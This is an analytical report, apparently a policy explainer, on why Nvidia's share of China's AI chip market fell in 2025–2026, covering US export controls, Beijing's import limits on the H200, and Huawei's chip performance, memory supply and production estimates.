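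Cheaper cards seem the best explanation for most of the 2026 figure, because they are consistent with both the large number of units and Nvidia's statements, but only a breakdown by product could settle it. The product mix also affects how well IDC's 34% reflects China's reliance on Nvidia. Nvidia supplied much less than 34% of China's new computing power if most of the 678,000 cards were gaming or workstation models, but it could have supplied much more if many were smuggled B200s.

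### One set of shipments, three market shares

An example shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 AI chips in a year, 60 from Nvidia and 40 from Huawei. The Huawei chips are all Ascend 910Cs, which have about 60% of the processing power of an H100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Nvidia chips are either all H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), or all H200s, which have the same TPP as an H100.

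The example assumes prices of $12,000 for an H20, $20,000 for a 910C and $30,000 for an H200. Only the H20 price comes from actual orders. The other two are round numbers chosen for the calculation.

| Measure | Nvidia's share if it sells 60 H20s | Nvidia's share if it sells 60 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 60% | 60% |
| Revenue | 47% | 69% |
| Compute | 27% | 71% |

In the H20 case, Nvidia's chips provide as much processing power as 9 H100s (60 × 0.15) and Huawei's as much as 24 (40 × 0.6), so Nvidia supplies 27% of the total (9 of 33). In the other case, Nvidia supplies nearly three-quarters of the processing power with the same unit share.

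Unit share is the easiest of the three to estimate because it only requires counting shipments, but it counts a small inference card the same as a top training chip. Revenue share partly reflects quality, since buyers pay more for better chips, but scarcity also raises prices. If H100s cost more in China because they are hard to get, Nvidia's revenue share rises even though its chips are no more capable. Most of that extra money would go to resellers, so it wouldn't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

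Compute share is the most relevant measure for AI development and the hardest to define. The example uses TPP, which does not account for the H20's fast memory. If each H20 counted as 1.2 H100s, in line with the Institute for Progress's estimate for inference, Nvidia's compute share in the first case would rise from 27% to 75%, with Huawei's figure unchanged.

The Institute for Progress estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The figure depends on whether the calculation uses 4-bit or 8-bit numbers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper.

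All of these shares measure new purchases. A company that bought H800s in 2023 can still train models on them in 2026, so Nvidia's chips could provide much of the computing power in use in China even if Nvidia had no new sales there. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power various owners hold, with a separate estimate for Chinese customers. For Nvidia's chips, it relies mainly on analysts' research, company statements and financial disclosures, so its estimates are less direct than a count of shipments.

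People sometimes confuse Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market with China's share of Nvidia's revenue. China accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and about 13% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 ($17 billion of $130.5 billion). Those percentages show how much Nvidia depended on Chinese customers, not how much the customers depended on Nvidia. They fell partly because Nvidia's sales elsewhere were growing so fast.

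Growth rates can also be mistaken for market shares. The headline of Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* gives Huawei a 60% share of the market in 2026, but the Financial Times passage the article quotes says Huawei's sales would rise by at least 60%, to perhaps $12 billion.

That $12 billion also casts doubt on Huang's claim that US policy forced Nvidia to give up a Chinese AI chip market worth $50 billion. If Huawei has about half of the market, as Bernstein forecast, and Bernstein was measuring revenue, the whole market would be worth about $24 billion. Huang may have meant what Chinese companies would spend if they could buy Nvidia's best chips, rather than what they spend now.

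## Why did Nvidia's share fall?

US export rules started the fall by taking Nvidia's strongest chips off the Chinese market, then the weaker versions it made to replace them. Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has also held down Nvidia's sales, even when Washington was willing to allow them. Chinese chipmakers grew throughout, with state support that began long before the controls. The main dispute is whether Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out even without the controls.

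### Fewer Nvidia chips and more from its rivals

IDC's shipment counts allow a rough division of the recent fall. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments in China dropped from about 1.21 million to 678,000. Those of all other suppliers, including AMD, rose from about 700,000 to 1.33 million, and Nvidia's share went from 64% to 34%. Changing only one side of the market at a time gives:

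Only the rivals change: 1.21 ÷ (1.21 + 1.33) ≈ 48%

Only Nvidia changes: 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.70) ≈ 49%

The fall in Nvidia's sales and the growth in its rivals' sales mattered almost equally, since either alone would have cut Nvidia to about half the market. The whole market grew by only about 5% over the year, which suggests that much of the rivals' growth came from customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips. These figures don't show whether those customers switched because Washington blocked Nvidia's chips, because Beijing discouraged buying them, or because Huawei's chips had become good enough.

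### What the US rules took away

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia could still sell strong chips in China, the A800 and H800. The H20, which followed the 2023 rule, was a much bigger step down and had far less processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Chinese buyers who cared mainly about processing power therefore had a reason to choose Huawei in 2025 that hardly any had in 2022.

Many buyers still wanted the H20 for its fast memory and Nvidia's familiar software. In spring 2025 the main obstacle was the US government, which halted H20 sales despite $16 billion of outstanding orders.

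American policy also held back Nvidia's competitors. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the Entity List keeps TSMC from making chips for Chinese designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. These designers have to compete with Huawei for limited advanced production at SMIC, which is under pressure to make both phone processors and AI chips for Huawei. If Washington had restricted Nvidia's exports but left Chinese designers free to use TSMC, Nvidia's share would probably have fallen faster.

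### How Beijing discouraged purchases

In July 2025, as Washington was reopening H20 sales, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. A state media campaign followed, and then a ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

H20 sales barely recovered. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 0.3% of the value of the spring orders. Beijing's pressure may not explain the whole shortfall, because the US licences came with the unusual 15% charge and Nvidia needed time to restart supply. But customers who had wanted 1.3 million of these chips in the spring bought only a few thousand in the autumn, even though Washington was no longer refusing to license them.

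Bresnick reported in June 2026 that Beijing had also recently told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. If officials enforced this on every operator, foreign suppliers' combined share of the data centre market would be below 50%. Nvidia's share was already well below that in the first half of 2026, so the requirement alone cannot explain it.

Bresnick wrote that officials also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering letting the laboratories have H200s for "advanced AI research and development". This makes sense for a government that wants to build up its own suppliers but still needs foreign ones. Most Chinese AI companies still trained their models on Nvidia chips, and James reported that DeepSeek was short of Huawei chips.

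The effects of Beijing's measures are harder to date than those of the US rules, because the Commerce Department publishes its thresholds and their effective dates, while Chinese officials often give companies instructions in private. Six months after Washington allowed sales of the H200, the Los Angeles Times described Beijing's public position on the chip as unclear.

### The H200 in 2026

Beijing's restrictions are clearest in the case of the H200, because Washington had permitted its export and Chinese companies wanted it. In January 2026, soon after the US decision, China reportedly agreed to accept some H200s (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*), but the first significant deliveries came only in August.

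The US side caused some of the delay. Nvidia said the licensing process had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two manufacturers had requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba.

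Two months later, on 14 July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so he was apparently not causing the delay.

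Chinese customers were also willing to buy. Early in 2026 Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the conditions that Washington planned to attach to the sales, and the companies sent back edits. Nvidia's top lawyer told members of Congress about this on 2 December, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The two companies would have had little reason to take part if they didn't intend to buy the chips.

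In August Beijing relented slightly. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Goel attributes the change to concern about whether China's leading AI developers could keep training advanced models. Each purchase still required approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Regulators wanted companies to keep most H200s outside the mainland, and allowed them to use the chips in Hong Kong, where data centre space and electricity are scarce.

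About 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong by early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese officials had reportedly indicated in July that they might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and even that many approvals would have left most of the stockpile outside the mainland.

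Nvidia continued to forecast no sales to China even as it made some. In August, Nvidia (2026) assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China for the quarter ending 25 October. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there that quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company did not say how much came from the H200 rather than other Hopper products.

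At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, which is consistent with several companies receiving about 10,000 each. It could not have paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia therefore probably still had most of the stockpile on its books, or had yet to record the sales.

The stockpile was large enough to change Nvidia's position in the market. If all 600,000 chips had entered the mainland in the first half of 2026 and other shipments had stayed the same, Nvidia's share would have been 49% instead of 34%. If each H200 had instead replaced another supplier's chip, the share would have been 64%, the same as a year earlier. Not all of the chips could have arrived that early, and one large delivery would raise the share only temporarily. But by 2026, Beijing's import decisions could change Nvidia's share by as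 much as it had changed over the previous year.

### After the Trump–Xi meetings

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings led to new trade bodies, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. It mentions no agreement on the H200. In Shenzhen, neither leader brought up AI chips in his opening remarks, and China's official account of the meeting did not mention the chips either, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

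On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had already stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

At least two explanations are plausible. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped sending them. Nvidia was also under intense political scrutiny at home. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with a woman whom US officials were investigating for possible help to Chinese intelligence and chip smugglers, and the board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls.

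On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government needed no further restrictions on sales of Nvidia's older chips to China, and Nvidia said that shipments had stopped despite earlier approvals. At the start of December, Washington had announced no new ban on the H200 and still allowed its sale to China, but Beijing had given no known approval for large-scale imports and Nvidia was not shipping the chip.

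### Did the controls hand the market to Huawei?

Huang blamed Washington's export controls. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had been "competing just fine" in China before the controls, and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". On this view, the controls let Huawei win customers that Nvidia would have kept in open competition. Huang was defending his company's right to sell, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is correct.

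Bresnick argues that continuing to supply China with chips will not keep it dependent. China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, he writes, and have spent heavily on domestic production ever since. He thinks they are buying foreign chips for as long as they need them while preparing to replace them. Brady Wang of the market research firm Counterpoint also told the Associated Press that China would probably keep pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia could sell there.

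Different parts of the timeline favour each side.

| Period | Main obstacle to Nvidia's sales | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Almost none for ordinary buyers | Huang: Nvidia dominated despite years of self-sufficiency policy |
| October 2022 to July 2025 | US limits, then the halt in H20 sales | Huang: Chinese companies kept ordering whatever Nvidia could legally sell |
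| August to December 2025 | Chinese pressure against the H20 | Bresnick: sales stayed low after Washington reopened them |
| January to October 2026 | US licensing at first, then Chinese import limits | Mostly Bresnick: Beijing rationed a much better chip |
| Since 17 November 2026 | Nvidia's own halt | Neither, because the reason is unknown |

The strongest evidence for Huang's view comes from the years before 2022. Beijing set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 (American Affairs puts its current third phase at 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion). Eight years later, Nvidia still had nearly all of the high-end market, so policy alone had not persuaded Chinese companies to buy Chinese AI chips.

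American Affairs makes a similar case about chipmaking tools. It says the claim that China has "always" aggressively pursued self-reliance is wrong for this industry, because Chinese factories were reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. It says the October 2022 controls greatly boosted Chinese toolmakers' efforts to sell to leading factories, which could no longer count on American equipment. It expects that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will probably be able to get half of its tools from domestic suppliers, even without government support.

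AI companies probably behaved much like chip factories, but the analogy is imperfect. A factory that changes its tools risks ruining its output, while a company that moves its AI work to Huawei's chips mainly has to rewrite software and accept slower machines.

Recent orders also suggest that Chinese suppliers have not simply won over Nvidia's customers. The Indian Express reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* that the three companies have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, which US rules still allow. They want the cards mainly for inference, the same work for which Beijing has been promoting Chinese chips.

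The orders, for 3 million cards, are probably inflated, since that is about three-quarters of all AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which gives customers a reason to ask for more than they need. But even a tenth of the orders would be 300,000 cards, so customers do prefer Nvidia.

Beijing's behaviour since 2025 is the best evidence for Bresnick's view. It let in tens of thousands of H200s instead of hundreds of thousands, though the H200 is far more powerful than the H20. If Beijing had only wanted to make up for what Washington withheld, it should have welcomed the chip. Beijing also objected when Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in November, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. It would have had little reason to object if it simply wanted American chips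 out of its economy. Both actions fit a plan to keep access to the best foreign chips while reserving much of the home market for domestic ones.

However, the H200 became available only after three years of controls. By then Huawei was a large supplier, and Chinese officials had seen Washington ban the H20, allow it again and charge for the licences. Bresnick himself writes that China knows the United States could cut off its chips at any time and that a pause in the restrictions won't change this. The controls may be a large part of why Beijing expects a cut-off. It is therefore as plausible that they caused its refusal to rely on the H200 as that it would have refused without them.

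The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Huang was explaining how Nvidia lost its position. Bresnick argues that "at this point" strict controls would do little to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, which doesn't settle how much they sped it up in 2022 and 2023. Both could be right if the controls gave Chinese suppliers a chance to compete and relaxing them now would not take that chance away.

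Settling this would require knowing what Beijing would have done if Chinese companies had been free to buy H100s and their successors since 2022. Ordinary server processors, which the United States never similarly banned for most Chinese buyers, offer an imperfect comparison. China Telecom still reserved two-thirds of its large 2024 server tender for domestic models, which supports Bresnick's view that Beijing seeks substitutes even where American supply continues. But China Telecom is state-owned, and the government would have found it harder to impose such a quota on ByteDance or Alibaba while Nvidia could still sell them its best chips.

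## Can Chinese chips replace US-designed ones?

Chinese chips can replace US-designed ones only in part so far. Huawei's chips run many AI models well and could handle most of the military tasks known from public records, and Chinese companies are preparing to train large models on them. But Huawei can't make enough of them, and many that it has sold contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. China is therefore less independent than Nvidia's shrinking share of its market suggests. A company that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's may still rely on a foreign memory maker, or on a stockpile of foreign memory that is running out.

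### How Huawei's chips compare

The table compares the two companies' chips on processing power (TPP), which largely determines how fast they can train a model, and on memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference.

The Ascend 950 can do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gives 300,000 trillion operations a second for a system of 384 of the older 910C chips. That is about 780 trillion per chip on 16-bit numbers, or a TPP of 12,500. The figures for Nvidia's B300 and Rubin follow from speeds and ratios that Epoch AI reports.

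| Chip | Sold from | Processing power (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 2,370 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |

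The two versions of the Ascend 950 share a processor but have different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request, and the 950DT for generating the answer and for training.

Huawei's 950DT matches the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H20 and has more than three times its processing power, so it is a good substitute for the chip that caused so much argument in 2025. It has about half the H200's processing power and five-sixths of its bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the 950DT's processing power, and Rubin has more than 17 times.

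The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it is faster at running models on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly do to save time and memory. TPP does not fully reflect this advantage because it gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, while the 950 does and can also do 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, is therefore only partly right to conclude from the lower TPP that Huawei's best chips are getting worse.

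Some industry analysts nevertheless consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures", according to the Los Angeles Times, which doesn't name the measures. The most likely one is memory capacity, since the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. The chips aren't comparable in processing power, and the 950PR has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth.

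Published speeds also somewhat overstate how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well, about three-quarters of what the specifications would suggest.

In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At that price, the 950DT offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300, which would give the two chips equal bandwidth per dollar.

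But a Chinese company can't legally buy a B300. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid between 398,000 and 437,350 yuan for each H200 it bought that autumn. At those prices, the 950DT offers about a third more bandwidth per yuan than the H200 but 10% to 20% less processing power. So in China, where scarcity has raised the price of Nvidia's chips, Huawei's chip is competitive on cost for customers who can get one.

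### Why linking many chips helps only in part

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks into one high-speed system. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, holds 72 chips in a single rack. On paper, the Huawei system has about 23% more processing power than an NVL72 full of B300s (384 × 12,500 is 4.8 million, and 72 × 54,000 is 3.9 million), but it needs more than five times as many chips.

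The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can hold 8,192 of the 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the 72-chip Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for late 2026. Huawei would be using about 114 times as many chips to achieve this.

The larger problem is that chips working on one model have to keep exchanging partial results, and they sit idle while they wait. As a hypothetical example, suppose each step of training takes 90 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of exchanging data. Seven times as many chips would cut the calculation to about 13 milliseconds. If the exchange still took 10, the step would take about 23, and training would run 4.4 times faster instead of seven. In practice, the exchange usually takes longer as the number of chips grows.

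Nvidia's rack has enough wiring for all 72 chips to send data to one another at their full speed of 900 gigabytes a second each. The CloudMatrix 384 does too, but its chips' full speed is 400 gigabytes a second. Huawei couldn't extend this design to 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD has layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast links, while data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the system down.

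Such a machine suits many recent models, which consist of numerous "experts", smaller networks of which only a few handle each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to do, and the messages between them are tiny, so the links' low bandwidth matters less. Epoch AI thinks clever software could narrow the gap in real performance this way. It cautions that there is too little evidence from commercial use to assume the gap disappears, and that so many optical connections use more power and fail more often.

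Large systems also use up scarce chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of the 950DTs in 2026, which would fill 39 SuperPoDs. Huawei says it is already deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, which would take 80% of that supply if it consists of 950DTs. The cluster is probably far from complete. Xu told journalists in September that the SuperPoDs were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027 (Huawei, 2026).

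City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) covers the same conference but describes the 950 system as already in large-scale commercial use. Xu's account is more believable because he had no reason to understate his company's progress.

The 910C systems are better established. City News Service reports that more than 1,000 are in use, up from just over 300 a year earlier. If every system were full, they would contain about 390,000 chips in total.

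### Making the processors

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older generation of ASML machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Rubin. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. Huawei's Xu has said that mainland China will trail in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

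Older machines make it costly to build big processors. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. A simple model gives:

Share of good dies = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones. A wafer would then produce more than three times as many good 400-square-millimetre dies as 665-square-millimetre ones. This is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. Actual yields will differ, partly because manufacturers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip.

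American Affairs, which is more optimistic about Chinese chipmaking than most American commentary, expects China's capacity for advanced chips to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It cites an analyst's calculation that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would produce three million AI chips a year. Huawei's current Ascend chips need two dies each, so that would be about 1.5 million Ascends if Huawei got all the dies. But 100,000 wafers is only about one month's production at the expected capacity. Factories could make many more AI processors by making fewer phone chips, so fabrication does not seem to be the tightest limit in 2026.

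### Finding enough memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to get. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, and US export controls have covered HBM since December 2024. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips shipped that year, so Huawei evidently had far more memory than SemiAnalysis had assumed.

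By September 2026 the shortage had raised prices throughout the industry. Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers were relying increasingly on the grey market, where HBM typically cost several times what foreign buyers paid. Huawei's quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months. The price of its 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

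CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is the most promising domestic supplier of HBM. American Affairs considers it the only mainland company with a well-documented path to making meaningful quantities. However, it expects CXMT to make mostly older generations in 2026, with limited early production of HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs. CXMT has also been unable to buy American chipmaking equipment since January 2025. Epoch AI is more optimistic and estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. If American Affairs is right that CXMT will make mostly older generations, that estimate is too high.

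Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using less demanding memory in the 950PR. Xu called it a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary low-power memory found in phones and laptops. The evidence is indirect. An apparent photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM, and the bandwidth is only half the 910C's. Huawei can probably buy this memory in China in large quantities, which is why the 950PR accounts for half of its expected output this year. With this memory, though, the chip does only part of the work well.

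### Foreign parts in domestic chips

The processors in Huawei's earlier chips often came from TSMC in Taiwan, despite the US ban. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through the Chinese company Sophgo. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million dies in 2023 and 2024, more than the Institute for Progress's figure of over two million. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

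Those dies could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's recent output. The 910C joins two of the older 910B chips in one package, as TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) explains. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, followed by 430,000 910Cs in 2026:

300,000 + 2 × 610,000 + 2 × 430,000 = 2.38 million dies

If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, Huawei would have needed almost exactly three million dies. TSMC may not have made them all, since Huawei also produced 910Bs earlier in 2024 and SMIC made an unknown number of dies. But the rise in Huawei's shipments through 2025 is poor evidence that Chinese factories could make AI processors in large numbers.

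The Ascend 950 is expected to depend much more on SMIC, so it is a better test of domestic production, though its memory supply is still mixed. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The last column converts each group into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
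| 950PR | Probably Chinese, and not true HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the total but provide 43% of the computing power, while chips with Chinese-made HBM provide only 14%. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling figures are guesses, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

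The stockpile is the larger and better-documented part of the HBM supply. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the US export control took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so this was enough for roughly 1.6 million chips before manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's HBM supply will depend on how fast CXMT expands and how much more Huawei can smuggle.

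### Moving away from Nvidia's software

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, appeared in 2018 and is still far less mature, so models often run less efficiently on Ascend chips than the hardware would allow. In the best-known example, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

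Huawei has since worked to make switching easier. It promised to open most of CANN's code to outside developers by the end of 2025, and it gave up some of the 950's chip area to support the style of programming that CUDA uses. Engineers at Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, argue that leading AI laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei has an obvious interest in that view, but DeepSeek's actions partly support it. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model for Ascend when it released the model in April 2026, and has since published tools to help other developers use the chips.

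Adapting a finished model is easier than training a new one. The Los Angeles Times cites analysts who believe that training models at DeepSeek's level still relies on Nvidia, although one, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks DeepSeek and Huawei are probably working hard to change that. The start-up Zhipu AI, however, has trained a model on domestic chips. Xu said that tests of training on the 950DT had gone well and that many developers would use it from 2027. That forecast suggests that few were doing so in 2026.

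CANN could improve quickly once Chinese laboratories start using it. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to find the faults in Huawei's. Software is probably the easiest of the three limits to overcome, since it needs engineers and time but no foreign machines or memory.

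### Estimates of the gap in output

Three groups have compared Huawei's production with that of American companies. All of them find a very large gap, but they counted different things.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's output | American output | Huawei's as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 chips | 4.5 million Nvidia chips | About 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million chips | 6.75 million Nvidia chips | About 4% |
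| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million chips | 10.1 million Nvidia chips | About 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million chips | 6.75 million Nvidia chips | Under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 5.9 million Nvidia chips | Under 4% |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million B300-equivalents | 1% to 2% |

The percentages measure computing power, so Huawei's share is much lower than it would be in a count of chips. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would increase production by half and introduce a better chip each year, so Huawei's share falls even as its output doubles. He used published specifications and counted only Nvidia and Huawei. Including other companies would widen the gap, because Google's AI chips would add about 34% to the American total for 2025, while Cambricon's would add about 12% to the Chinese total.

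In his December 2025 estimates, McGuire meant the high case to be generous to Huawei. It assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, twice the highest public estimate and four times the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. IDC has since counted 812,000 and Epoch AI has estimated 800,000, so the high case now looks realistic. American officials had badly underestimated Huawei's output, though the company still reached only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

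The outcome for 2026 will probably fall between his two cases. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half, by IDC's count, so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. That would be a steep rise, but large-scale production of the 950DT was due to begin in those months.

The Institute for Progress's figures, the lowest of the three, come from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former US official who favours tighter controls. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so the institute's upper figure equals about 540,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's 880,000. If Epoch AI left out the 950PR, which has weaker memory, its total would fall to about 500,000, within the institute's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from whether a chip without true HBM counts as an advanced AI chip.

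Huawei compares slightly better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on processing power. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in processing power and 1.4% in bandwidth.

### What Chinese buyers could get instead

These comparisons set Huawei's output against Nvidia's chips for the whole world, most of which Nvidia would never have sold in China. They help in judging how fast each country's AI companies could expand using only domestic suppliers, leaving aside the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. They don't show how much of China's demand Huawei can meet.

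By May 2026, Washington had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips that Chinese companies could have imported. Together they had about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is likely to make this year. The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong would have added computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output. Beijing refused most of these chips to protect its domestic suppliers.

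Chinese companies are short of chips. In June 2026, TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* described a widening gap between supply and demand and attributed it to limited access to fabrication, HBM and advanced packaging. ByteDance was so short of computing power in 2026 that Iluvatar CoreX, one of its smaller suppliers, doubled its shipments to 100,000 chips and handed over some that it had set aside for itself. Xu acknowledged that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, saying, "We can only supply based on how much that's produced."

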